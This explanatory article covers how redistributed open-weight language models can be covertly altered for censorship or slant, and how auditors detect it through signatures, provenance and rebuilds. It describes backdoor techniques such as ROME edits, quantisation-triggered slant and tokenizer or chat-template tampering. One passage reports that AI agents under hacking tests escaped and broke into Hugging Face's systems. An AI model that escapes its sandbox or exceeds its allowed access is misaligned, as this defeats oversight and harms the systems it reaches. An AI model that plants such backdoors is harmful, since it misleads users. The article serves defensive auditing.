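# Detecting censorship or propaganda fine-tuning in redistributed open-weight models

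## How a republished model can be altered and what it is compared with

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run, change and publish again. A redistributed model is a copy or derivative published by someone other than the original developer. Most redistributed models are made for ordinary reasons, such as reducing the file size, specialising the model in medicine or law, or fixing a bug. The techniques used for these changes can also make a model refuse, evade or leave out things it could otherwise say (suppression), or systematically favour one party's account in its answers (slant). Most public evidence of either concerns Chinese models, but any government, company or private publisher can use the same techniques.

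To check whether someone has altered a redistributed model to add censorship or propaganda, an auditor compares it with a reference model, usually its claimed parent. What the auditor can learn depends on which part of the model was altered and how much of both models the auditor can inspect.

### What a model consists of

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. A model's weights are the billions of numerical values set during training. The software uses the weights to calculate, for a given sequence of tokens, the probability of every token that could come next. It chooses one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

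The tokenizer converts text to token numbers and back. As the security consultancy ControlPlane explains, the model produces only integers, which a vocabulary file turns into readable words. The words a user sees therefore depend on the vocabulary file as well as the weights.

A chat model also needs a chat template. The model can only continue a single sequence of tokens, so the template turns the conversation into one, with control tokens to mark where the user's turn begins or where the system's instructions end. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two models fine-tuned from the same Mistral-7B base whose templates use different markers, and warns that the wrong markers make a model perform drastically worse. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) treats the template as a program. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions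 and loops, and they run at every exchange, before the user's message reaches the model.

Publishers usually distribute these parts together. The folder that Meta publishes for Llama 3.1 8B has four files for the weights and smaller files for the tokenizer, special tokens and settings, according to the documentation for *quantize*, a tool in llama.cpp, a popular open-source project for running models on ordinary computers. GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, packs the weights, tokenizer and template into a single file.

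### From the developer to the user

A developer typically uploads full-precision weights to a hub, a public site for hosting models, of which Hugging Face is the largest. Those files are too big for many machines, and Fogel and colleagues point out that developers mostly leave it to community members to make the compact versions that people run. They counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026.

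A republished model can be several generations removed from the original. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 derivatives in a family tree of five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation. About a third of all the models mapped had no model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model, and a derivative's card tended to be shorter than its parent's.

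These family trees rely on what publishers declare. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the publisher names the parent in a field called base_model, and the hub infers the relation (adapter, merge, quantized or finetune) unless the publisher specifies it. The documentation describes no test of the weights, although inherited weights are what make a model a derivative. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, annotators counted a model as derived if it took another model's weights and then added training, quantisation or merging, but not if it only shared an architecture.

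Suppose a developer releases Harbour-8B, a general chat model with 8 billion weights, at 16-bit precision. A republisher uploads Harbour-8B-Finance, a single 4-bit GGUF file, with a card that names Harbour-8B as the parent and mentions training on company filings. An analyst at a pension fund notices that the finance version discusses bad loans at most large banks in detail but gives only two vague sentences about one state-owned bank. The hub labels the model "quantized", which is accurate but leaves out the more important step, the training. The label omits it because the republisher trained the model before quantising it and never uploaded the full-precision version in between.

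### Ways of altering a model

Full fine-tuning continues the model's training on example questions paired with the answers the publisher wants. An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Every weight can change, though most change only slightly. The same procedure that would teach a model accounting terms will teach it to refuse questions on one subject if the examples pair those questions with refusals.

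A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, achieves much the same with far fewer numbers. Training leaves the base weights unchanged and learns a difference for some of the weight matrices, as the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 adapter, whose thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, needs 131,072 entries for it, less than 1 per cent as many. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a guide for people releasing their first model, describes two ways to publish the result. The publisher can upload the adapter alone, which works only with the exact base model, or add it to the base weights (W + ΔW) and upload one complete model. A separate adapter is convenient for an auditor because the file contains little besides the learned difference. If the publisher has added it to the base weights, the auditor needs the original base weights to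 recover that difference.

Direct editing changes a few weights by calculation rather than by training on examples. The best-known demonstration is *PoisonGPT* (2023), by Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security, a company working on ways to prove where models come from. They applied Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for rewriting a single factual association, to GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model said that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon, but still answered another question correctly. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1 per cent.

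They uploaded the model under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Hugging Face allows only EleutherAI's own administrators to upload to the real account, so the imitation relied on readers overlooking the missing letter. The AI Incident Database records that the page warned it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but the page did not disclose that the model would spread a falsehood. Hugging Face disabled the repository after its uploaders publicly described the model as malicious.

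ToxiGen does not test knowledge of moon landings, so a nearly equal score shows only that an unrelated test can miss a narrow edit. Anyone who asked the model about the moon landing would have noticed the edit. But an auditor may not know what to ask, and a republisher with a political motive has many more subjects to choose from.

Merging combines the weights of several models, in the simplest case by averaging them. *Model Merging* (2026) states that the source models must all be fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and uses 27 descendants of Mistral-7B from Hugging Face. A merged model can therefore inherit behavior from a source model that the publisher of the merge never examined. The base_model field can list several parents, but again only if the publisher fills it in.

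Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision. In the simplest scheme, the software chooses a step size s and replaces each weight w with s × round(w/s). With a step of 0.02, the weights 0.031 and 0.044 both become 0.04. The weight 0.029 becomes 0.02, so its distance from 0.031 grows from 0.002 to 0.02. Rounding can therefore erase or enlarge a change that fine-tuning made. According to llama.cpp, a common "4-bit" method, which uses about 4.9 bits per weight, shrinks Llama 3.1 8B from 32.1 GB to 4.9 GB.

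Quantisation can change which topics a model refuses, though many users regard it as mere compression. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined R1-1776-70B, a version of DeepSeek's R1-70B that the search company Perplexity had fine-tuned to remove political censorship. The 8-bit version refused ten clusters of politically sensitive topics, while the 16-bit version refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service was running a quantised version, and the company had fixed the fault by 8 April 2025. Perhaps the fine-tuning had moved many weights by less than a rounding step, but this is a guess, because Rager and colleagues did not trace the mechanism. A publisher can also produce the effect on purpose. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026)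 built models that passed their checks at full precision and took on a political slant once quantised.

Editing a model's template or tokenizer leaves its weights unchanged, so a comparison of the weights alone would not detect either edit. Fogel and colleagues changed the answers of eighteen models from seven families by altering only the template. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, demonstrated the equivalent for tokenizers. Changing the text assigned to a token number changes the word the user reads, even though the model outputs the same number. The chipmaker NVIDIA adds that the tokenizer is a plaintext file, which makes it much easier to modify than weights.

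Most auditors who look for such edits will nevertheless find harmless ones. Willison reports in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that Daniel and Michael Han found bugs in the tokenizer and template of Microsoft's Phi-4 and published corrected GGUF files. Their company, Unsloth, also announced template fixes in its copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. A changed template warrants a line-by-line reading, which can mean hundreds of lines, but the change alone is not evidence of tampering.

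### Three questions about a copy

People who ask whether a copy is "genuine" may be asking whether its files are the ones the publisher released, which model it descends from, or how its behaviour differs from its parent's. These questions require different evidence, and a reassuring answer to either of the first two is weak evidence of how the copy behaves.

A checksum or signature can show that a download matches what the publisher released, but the publisher may have released a model that was already biased. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese open models carry some political discipline in their weights at release. If so, a copy that matches the official files carries the same discipline. In the invented case, the analyst could verify every byte of Harbour-8B-Finance without learning anything more about the state-owned bank.

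Knowing which model another was derived from also doesn't show how its behavior changed. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-70B by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B further for reasoning. When Rager and colleagues searched both models for refused topics, Llama answered questions about human rights and the Chinese political system, while the DeepSeek model refused. They knew from the lineage which model to use for comparison, but found the difference only by running both.

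In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that model forensics involves identifying a model and determining how it has been modified since release. Developers give little help with either task. The researchers surveyed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families and found no mention of any provenance technique, though they caution that some developers may use such techniques without reporting them.

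When an auditor compares behaviour, the choice of reference model matters as much as the choice of questions. Comparing Harbour-8B-Finance with Harbour-8B as released mixes together the effects of the finance training, the rounding to 4 bits and any edits to the template. If the auditor quantises Harbour-8B by the same method, rounding affects both models. Running Harbour-8B-Finance with Harbour-8B's template shows how much the template contributes. A finance fine-tune of Harbour-8B from an unrelated publisher, if one exists, would help the auditor judge whether any model trained on company filings would turn vague about that bank.

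Differences in precision also complicate weight comparisons. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) calls a direct comparison between a 4-bit base and a 16-bit fine-tune uninformative because the formats differ. The auditor first has to convert both to a common format, and the rounding error remains. That error does not necessarily hide which model came from which. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports a method that, with weights in a common format, correctly told parent from child in all 65 pairs after only the child was rounded to 8 bits. This rounding is finer than the finance model's 4 bits.

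### What the auditor can get hold of

Ideally, the auditor has the files of both the copy and its parent. Sometimes only the copy's files are available, because the developer has withdrawn the parent or the republisher never named it. If the copy runs on someone else's server, the auditor may receive the model's probabilities for possible next tokens, or only the finished text.

Researchers have reconstructed models' family trees from weights alone and built statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Casper and colleagues also cite a newer method that infers descent from outputs, so it can work without the files. Rager and colleagues relied on prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Anyone with the files can do this, but services rarely allow it. Anthropic's service did in 2025, but Rager and colleagues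 found that most popular ones, including those for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok, did not.

| Check | Files of both models | Files of the copy only | Output probabilities | Text through a service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the files against the publisher's release | Yes | Only against published checksums or signatures | No | No |
| Read the template and tokenizer | Yes, side by side | Yes, with nothing to compare | No | No |
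| Rebuild the copy from its declared inputs | Yes, if the recipe is known | No | No | No |
| Test descent from the weights | Yes | Only against other candidate parents | No | No |
| Test descent from outputs | Yes | If a candidate parent is reachable | If a candidate parent is reachable | Sometimes, with less information |
| Put the same questions to copy and parent | Yes | If a service offers the parent | If the parent is reachable | If the parent is reachable |
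| Prefill the answer | Yes | Yes, on the copy | If the service permits it | If the service permits it |
| Compare output probabilities | Yes | Copy's only, unless a service supplies the parent's | If available for both | No |
| Compare weights or internal activations | Yes | No; the copy's can only be inspected | No | No |

When users access a model through a service, the operator can add hidden instructions, filter the answers or change the model's precision without notice, so a refusal may come from the operator's software rather than the weights. The pension fund's analyst avoids this problem by running Harbour-8B-Finance locally. The analyst can also download Harbour-8B, but doesn't have the full-precision fine-tune that came between the two.

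## Checking that the files are the ones the publisher released

Before comparing Harbour-8B and Harbour-8B-Finance, the pension fund's analyst should check that each download is what its publisher released. The check matters more for Harbour-8B because every later test uses it as the reference. If someone had replaced it with a version that was also vague about the state-owned bank, the two models' answers would match and the analyst would wrongly clear the finance model.

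### Hashes, signatures, certificates and logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Two people can therefore confirm that they hold the same 16 GB file by comparing 64 characters. A hash posted beside the download mainly catches accidental corruption, because an intruder who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too.

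A digital signature ties a hash to whoever holds a particular key. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key with anyone. Software calculates the signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the matching private key produced the signature.

A public key doesn't show who owns it. A certificate is a signed statement by a certificate authority that a key belongs to a particular company, person or email address. The open-source project Sigstore issues certificates that last just long enough to sign one model, as described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Publishers prove who they are by logging in to an existing account, so they have no long-term key to lose. The drawback, according to the open-source news site LWN, is that everyone relies on a handful of identity providers.

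A transparency log is a public record from which no one can remove entries without being detected. Sigstore records each signature and its certificate in such a log. The entry lets users check a signature long after the certificate has expired. It also prevents a rogue employee from secretly signing a model in the company's name, provided someone at the company monitors the log.

### Signing a model step by step

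The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, combined these tools in a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes one signature that covers the weights, configuration files and tokenizer. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends the format and sets out the procedure in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). If the developer of Harbour-8B used OMS with Sigstore, the steps would be as follows.

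1. The signing software hashes every file in the release. Hashing the files separately is faster, because a computer can process several at once, and users who need only some of the files can check only those.
2. The software writes a manifest, which lists each file with its hash. The manifest has a fixed layout, so the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest. Editing a model file would change its hash, and editing the manifest to match would invalidate the signature. The signature goes into a separate file, which leaves the model files untouched.
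4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in its transparency log. Developers can also sign with a company certificate or a bare key, and then don't need this step.
5. The analyst runs the verification command, giving the identity that should have signed the model and the provider that vouches for it. The software checks the signature, hashes the files on the analyst's disk and compares them with the manifest. One mismatch is enough to fail the model.

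The analyst has to learn the signer's expected identity from somewhere other than the download page, such as the developer's own website. Anyone can get a Sigstore certificate for their own account, so a check that accepts any valid signature would also accept an impostor's.

CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as soon as they finish training it, because an insider could alter an unsigned model before publication. Users should verify the signature again just before loading the model into memory, since files can change on disk as well as in transit.

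### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature shows that someone who controlled the signing identity signed these exact bytes. It does not show how they trained the model or whether its answers are slanted. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

A publisher can also sign statements about a model, such as what inputs and process produced it or what it scored on a benchmark. The signature proves who made the statement but not that it is true. CoSAI notes that users can stop trusting an author who makes false statements, but someone first has to discover that they are false.

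The signer may not be the model's developer. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them there, and users verify them with NVIDIA's certificate. The signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. To know whether they are also the ones Meta released, a user has to trust NVIDIA or compare them with Meta's.

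### How the check goes wrong

Releases are often unsigned, so a missing signature is not evidence of tampering. The analyst can still hash the download and compare the result with the hash of a copy taken directly from the developer's account. A match shows that the two copies are identical, though an intruder with access to the developer's account could have replaced the original.

The files behind a link can also change after an auditor has examined them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that companies' servers typically fetch models through a changeable reference and verify nothing. Digest pinning prevents this by recording the hashes of the approved version and having the server refuse anything else. Pinning complements a signature check, which on its own would accept any version the developer had ever signed, including an outdated one.

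Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards adds up to 53 per cent. He also reports that producers have begun to sign models but that checking at the point of download "remains manual", and a signature gives no protection unless someone verifies it.

Verification also doesn't help people who have gone to the wrong publisher. On 7 May 2026 HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main addition was an instruction to run a script, which installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The function that fetched this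 software had a name suggesting that it verified checksums, but it started by turning off a security check on the connection.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. This impostor wanted passwords, but someone could distribute a slanted model the same way, as the "EleuterAI" upload of PoisonGPT showed in 2023. The impostor could also have added a valid signature as Open-OSS, and the check would have failed only for users who required the signer to be OpenAI.

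The check can also miss tampering if the manifest omits files that affect the answers. In May 2026 HiddenLayer edited single entries in the tokenizer file of Microsoft's Phi-4. Token 3973 normally stands for "ls", the command that lists the files in a folder. HiddenLayer changed its text to a command that deletes a file, and the user's computer received that command instead. A publisher could similarly replace a politically charged word with a milder one, although the substitution would appear wherever the model used that token. Fine-tuning does not regenerate the vocabulary, so copies fine-tuned from the altered model keep the edit.

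A signature over the weights alone would still verify after such an edit. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that such partial signing is common and that people often modify or add templates after signing. Signing the entire release and verifying it all when the model runs would have blocked the attack in that study, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this. OMS can cover the tokenizer and template if the signer includes them. The verifier should also reject any file not listed in the manifest, because adding a template doesn't change the hashes of the listed files. For a GGUF file, a single hash covers the weights, tokenizer and template.

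### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and says it was the first major model hub to do so. The catalogue marks these models with a badge, and users can download the signature and check it themselves.

In a *Case Study* (2025), OpenSSF lists Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but it describes the work there as an experiment with a prototype and doesn't say how many models have been signed. In the prototype, the hub signs each model automatically during the upload, using the uploader's account as the identity, so publishers don't have to install anything or manage a key.

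Hugging Face has long allowed users to sign commits, the individual changes that make up a repository's history, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 per cent. A signed commit also provides less assurance than a signed release, because it authenticates only one set of changes and someone can later add an unsigned one. The study's counts predate OMS and would not include a signature file uploaded alongside a model, so we can infer little from them about how many publishers use the newer format.

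Without signatures, users depend on the hub to keep the files intact. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report.

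In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It made a stronger statement about its own container images and published packages, which it said it had "verified clean". According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarises the company's later reconstruction, the agents obtained write permissions, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that had shipped through its software supply chain.

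These findings make widespread tampering with models unlikely, but users have to rely on the company's logs and its interpretation of them. If developers had signed their models before uploading them, users could have checked the files themselves, because an intruder at the hub cannot alter a signed file without invalidating the signature. Signing during the upload, as in the Kaggle prototype, gives weaker protection because an intruder who controlled the hub's login and signing systems might be able to sign an altered model in the uploader's name. The transparency log would record that signature, but the real publisher would have to notice it.

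### What package signing has taught

Programmers have faced the same problem for much longer with packages, the ready-made code they download from public registries. PyPI, the main registry for Python, used to accept signatures made with PGP, a system in which publishers create and look after their own long-lived keys. In May 2023 it announced that it would silently ignore new PGP signatures, citing long-standing problems (PyPI, 2023). When it reviewed the old signatures, it found many that neither it nor its users could verify (PyPI, 2024).

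*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) measured how many uploads in 2023 were signed and how many of the signatures were valid.

| Registry | What publishers sign | Policy on signing | Signed | Valid, of those signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
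| PyPI | Python packages | Discouraged, then ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Commits to model repositories | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits were signed, and 296 of those signatures were valid. The researchers had to rely on the site's own validity checks because Hugging Face does not publish its users' public keys and declined their request for access. They could not find out why the other signatures failed.

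On Maven Central and PyPI, more than 99 per cent of the signature failures involved public keys, mostly missing, expired or revoked ones. An invalid signature there usually resulted from poor key management rather than an attack. Docker Hub had no failures because its tool manages the keys and blocks uploads of bad signatures.

Schorlemmer and colleagues found that registry policy had a visible effect on signing, while well-known attacks, such as the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, did not. The evidence is correlational because the registries differ in many ways, but the gap between 97 per cent and 1 per cent is hard to attribute to anything other than Maven's signing requirement. A model hub that wants signed models will probably have to require signatures or create them automatically.

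Much of the signing on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, is also automatic. In a sample of popular projects, a third of all commits had a correct signature, according to *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025). But GitHub automatically signs commits that people make through its website. Without those and commits by bots, the share was 9.65 per cent.

Newer systems avoid the trouble with keys by using Sigstore. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, introduced signed provenance statements in 2023, and PyPI followed in 2024. PyPI's statements link a package to the source repository and the exact commit that produced it, and PyPI rejects any that it cannot verify at upload. Its recommended publishing method produces them by default. Sigstore reported that just over 5 per cent of the top 360 projects had them at launch.

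Adoption is still low. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) examined npm, PyPI and the main registries for Rust and Ruby, and found such statements for 2.0 to 6.6 per cent of packages, depending on the registry. That is far more than the share of signed commits on Hugging Face in 2023, though the two studies counted different things.

All these figures describe what publishers do. Researchers ran the checks behind the validity rates themselves, so the rates don't measure how many users verify anything before installing it. Some registries do not make these checks. NuGet, Microsoft's package registry, supports a countersignature that shows which registry distributed a package, but *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that the installation software does not enforce it by default.

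### Why altered copies lose the signature

Even if every developer signed its models, most republished copies would not match those signatures. Quantising, merging or fine-tuning a model changes its bytes and therefore its hashes. So does converting the weights to another file format, even if every weight keeps its value. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each such transformation requires new hashes and a new signature. A separately published LoRA adapter is a partial exception, because the developer's signature on the base model remains valid and only the adapter needs a new one.

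In the invented case, a signature on Harbour-8B helps the analyst obtain a sound reference model. It cannot help with Harbour-8B-Finance, because the republisher changed the weights. The republisher could sign the finance model, which would protect it against later tampering and show who is responsible for it. That signature would not show that the republisher started from Harbour-8B or made only the changes the card describes.

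Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, argue that the person who quantises a model is usually not the person who signed the original weights, and that someone who has put a backdoor in the quantised file can sign it just as validly as an honest publisher. CoSAI would like each party to sign its own output and identify the signed model it started from, so that users could trace a file back to the developer. Each link would still be the signer's own account of what they did. Liu and Tsai argue that confirming a quantised file came from the signed weights requires someone to repeat the quantisation and compare the hashes, much as people do with reproducible builds of ordinary software.

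## Rebuilding a derived model from its declared inputs

Liu and Tsai's proposal to repeat a quantisation and compare hashes borrows a practice from ordinary software. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies. Source code is the text programmers write, and a program called a compiler turns it into the binary file a computer runs. Anyone can read open source code, but most people install ready-made binaries and cannot easily tell whether they match the source.

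A signature identifies who signed a binary, but an independent rebuild can catch a signer who is lying about its origin, because it tests whether the binary came from the published source.

### The xz backdoor

xz is a compression tool included in most Linux systems. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan spent three years gaining the project's trust and then released two versions with hidden code. The code let an attacker run commands through ssh, the standard program for logging in to remote machines. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that part of the backdoor was only in the release archives. The public source repository contained most of the malicious code, disguised as test files, but lacked the lines that unpacked and ran it. Jia Tan had signed the archives, so a signature check would have passed. Freund found the backdoor because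 logins on his machine had slowed from about 0.3 to 0.8 seconds.

In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) tested whether rebuilding xz would have exposed the backdoor. He built xz from the release archive and from the repository, then compared the two resulting copies of the library that the backdoor modified. Comparing the source files would have been less useful, because maintainers often add harmless generated files to an archive.

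At first the two libraries were identical, because the malicious script activated only in builds for certain Linux distributions and Malka's build was not for one of them. When he set the variable that the script checked for, the library built from the archive was 258 KB and the other was 210 KB. A rebuild therefore detects only changes that affect the output under the conditions tested. If a republisher offers a model at several precisions, an auditor who rebuilds only the 8-bit file has not checked the 4-bit one.

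### When the tools are compromised

A rebuild can also fail if the tools are compromised. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how to hide an attack in a compiler.

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it inserts a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
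3. The attacker compiles this source, installs the resulting binary and deletes both changes from the source.

The source is now clean, but every compiler built with the altered binary also contains the attack. Someone who rebuilds the compiler with that binary therefore gets a perfect match.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a defence that uses a second compiler. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. The first result may not match the suspect binary byte for byte, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But it should behave as the source specifies, so the second compilation should produce exactly what an untampered copy of the suspect compiler would have produced. If the second result matches the suspect binary, that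 binary corresponds to its source.

The method requires a compiler that gives repeatable results and a second compiler free of any attack that would affect the test. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a formal proof and applies the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC. Even after a match, people still need to read the source, because it could contain an undisguised attack.

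If a republisher supplies a script for converting, merging or quantising weights, and that script also alters certain weights, anyone who runs it will reproduce the altered file. The auditor should use an independently obtained program that implements the same method, or at least read the script first.

### How often software rebuilds match

Debian, a large Linux distribution, constantly rebuilds the packages it distributes and compares them with the originals. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) reports that, as of May, 97.2 per cent of packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs matched in the release then in preparation and 95.6 per cent in the current one. The most common causes of a mismatch are timestamps and the names of the build folders.

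Reproducible Builds also stress-tests Debian packages by deliberately varying the build conditions. In the coming release, 95.4 per cent of packages passed and 3.3 per cent built successfully but produced different files. Paul Gevers of Debian's release team argues that rebuilding what Debian actually ships is what matters to users. A model auditor should likewise start with the publisher's stated software and hardware, and vary them only afterwards.

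Debian now enforces reproducible builds. In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's software would block new packages that don't build reproducibly and existing ones that stop doing so, though maintainers can request exceptions.

Results for Python packages are more mixed. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study of 12,180 Python package releases, in which two automated rebuilding tools produced byte-identical files only 15.4 and 19.1 per cent of the time. When the source matched, the researchers applied rules that discount harmless differences and found that 60.2 and 78.9 per cent of the rebuilds were equivalent. Auditors can similarly compare the weights inside two model files whose labels or timestamps differ.

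The same report covers F-Droid, a catalogue of Android apps. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had previously reproduced. They succeeded with 83 per cent, and 94 per cent of those still matched exactly. Most failures occurred because a component was no longer available. A model's parent can disappear from a hub in the same way, so an auditor should keep a copy of the parent and of the software used.

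### Why repeated calculations differ

Compiling mostly manipulates text and instructions, whereas training a model involves enormous numbers of additions and multiplications. Computers round nearly every result, so the order of the additions can change the total.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example that adds 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in that order at 32-bit precision and rounding the total to 16 bits gives 23.390625. Adding 0.2 before the longer number gives 23.375. The true sum lies almost exactly halfway between two numbers that the 16-bit format can represent, so a tiny error in the 32-bit sum decides which way the total rounds.

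A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPUs split it differently. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow. Srivastava and colleagues trained with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU and still got different weights.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, where one machine repeats its own result, from reproducibility, where different machines produce exactly the same result. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the deterministic mode in PyTorch, a popular training framework, guarantees repeatable results only for one release on one platform. Results can also differ, according to *OPEN-1B*, because the same seed produces different random numbers on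 different hardware, and because changing the number of GPUs usually changes the order of the training data.

Hardware differences also affect behavioural tests. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same model, prompt and software can give different answers on different GPUs, even when the software always chooses the most probable token. An auditor should therefore run the copy and its parent on the same type of machine.

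### What to expect from each operation

The publisher has to identify every input file by its hash and share the software version and settings. The table lists the other inputs and how closely, given the arithmetic, a rebuilt model should match the published one. Bugs and unrecorded settings can prevent that match.

| Operation | Inputs to publish | What can vary | Agreement to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
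| Format conversion | Original files and output precision | Timestamps and descriptive fields | Identical weights, and usually identical files |
| Adapter merging | Base model, adapter, scaling factor and precision | Order of additions | Identical on the same setup; elsewhere, occasional differences of one rounding step |
| Weight merging | Every source model, the method and the proportions | Random choices in some methods | Usually identical if the seed and setup match |
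| Quantisation | Full-precision weights, method and any calibration text | Choices made during calibration | Identical for simple rounding; calibrated methods may need the same setup |
| Fine-tuning | Base model, ordered data, code, seed and hardware | Order of additions, random numbers and data order | Identical only with careful controls; otherwise similar behaviour |
| Pretraining | The same, with the full training corpus and starting weights | The same, across many machines | Identical only if the developer planned for it |

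Format conversion mainly copies numbers into a new layout. Some converters rearrange the rows of a matrix, which an auditor can reverse exactly. If a converter also lowers the precision, it rounds the numbers the same way each time. An unexplained difference in the weights is therefore a strong reason to investigate.

To merge a rank-16 LoRA adapter, the software computes each entry of BA as a sum of 16 products, scales it, and adds it to the base weight. Different hardware may add the products in a different order, which occasionally changes how the result is rounded. The resulting differences between the rebuilt and released weights should be rare, small and scattered. A cluster of larger differences in a few layers would suggest another edit.

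An average of several models is simpler to rebuild because each new weight depends on only one weight from each source. Some methods randomly discard some of the differences between models, so the publisher also has to share the random seed. A successful rebuild confirms the list of source models, but the auditor still has to examine each one for slant.

### Requantising as a check

Quantisation is the most useful operation to repeat because it is common, takes little compute and, in its simple form, gives exact results. In symmetric 8-bit rounding, the software finds the largest absolute weight and divides it by 127 to get the step size. The stored integers, which count steps from zero, therefore run from −127 to 127.

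If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.8/127, or about 0.0063. Rounding to the nearest multiple can move a weight by at most half a step, about 0.0031. A weight of 0.5 is 79.4 steps from zero, so the software stores 79, which stands for 0.4976. If the file contains 78 instead, the weight becomes 0.4913, a change of 0.0087, which is more than simple rounding can produce.

One innocent explanation is calibrated quantisation, which runs sample text through the model and tries to preserve its outputs rather than each weight. It may round a weight away from the nearest value to offset errors elsewhere. The auditor then also needs the sample text, because the choice of text can affect which behaviour survives. Real formats divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own step size, so the auditor has to calculate the rounding limit for each block.

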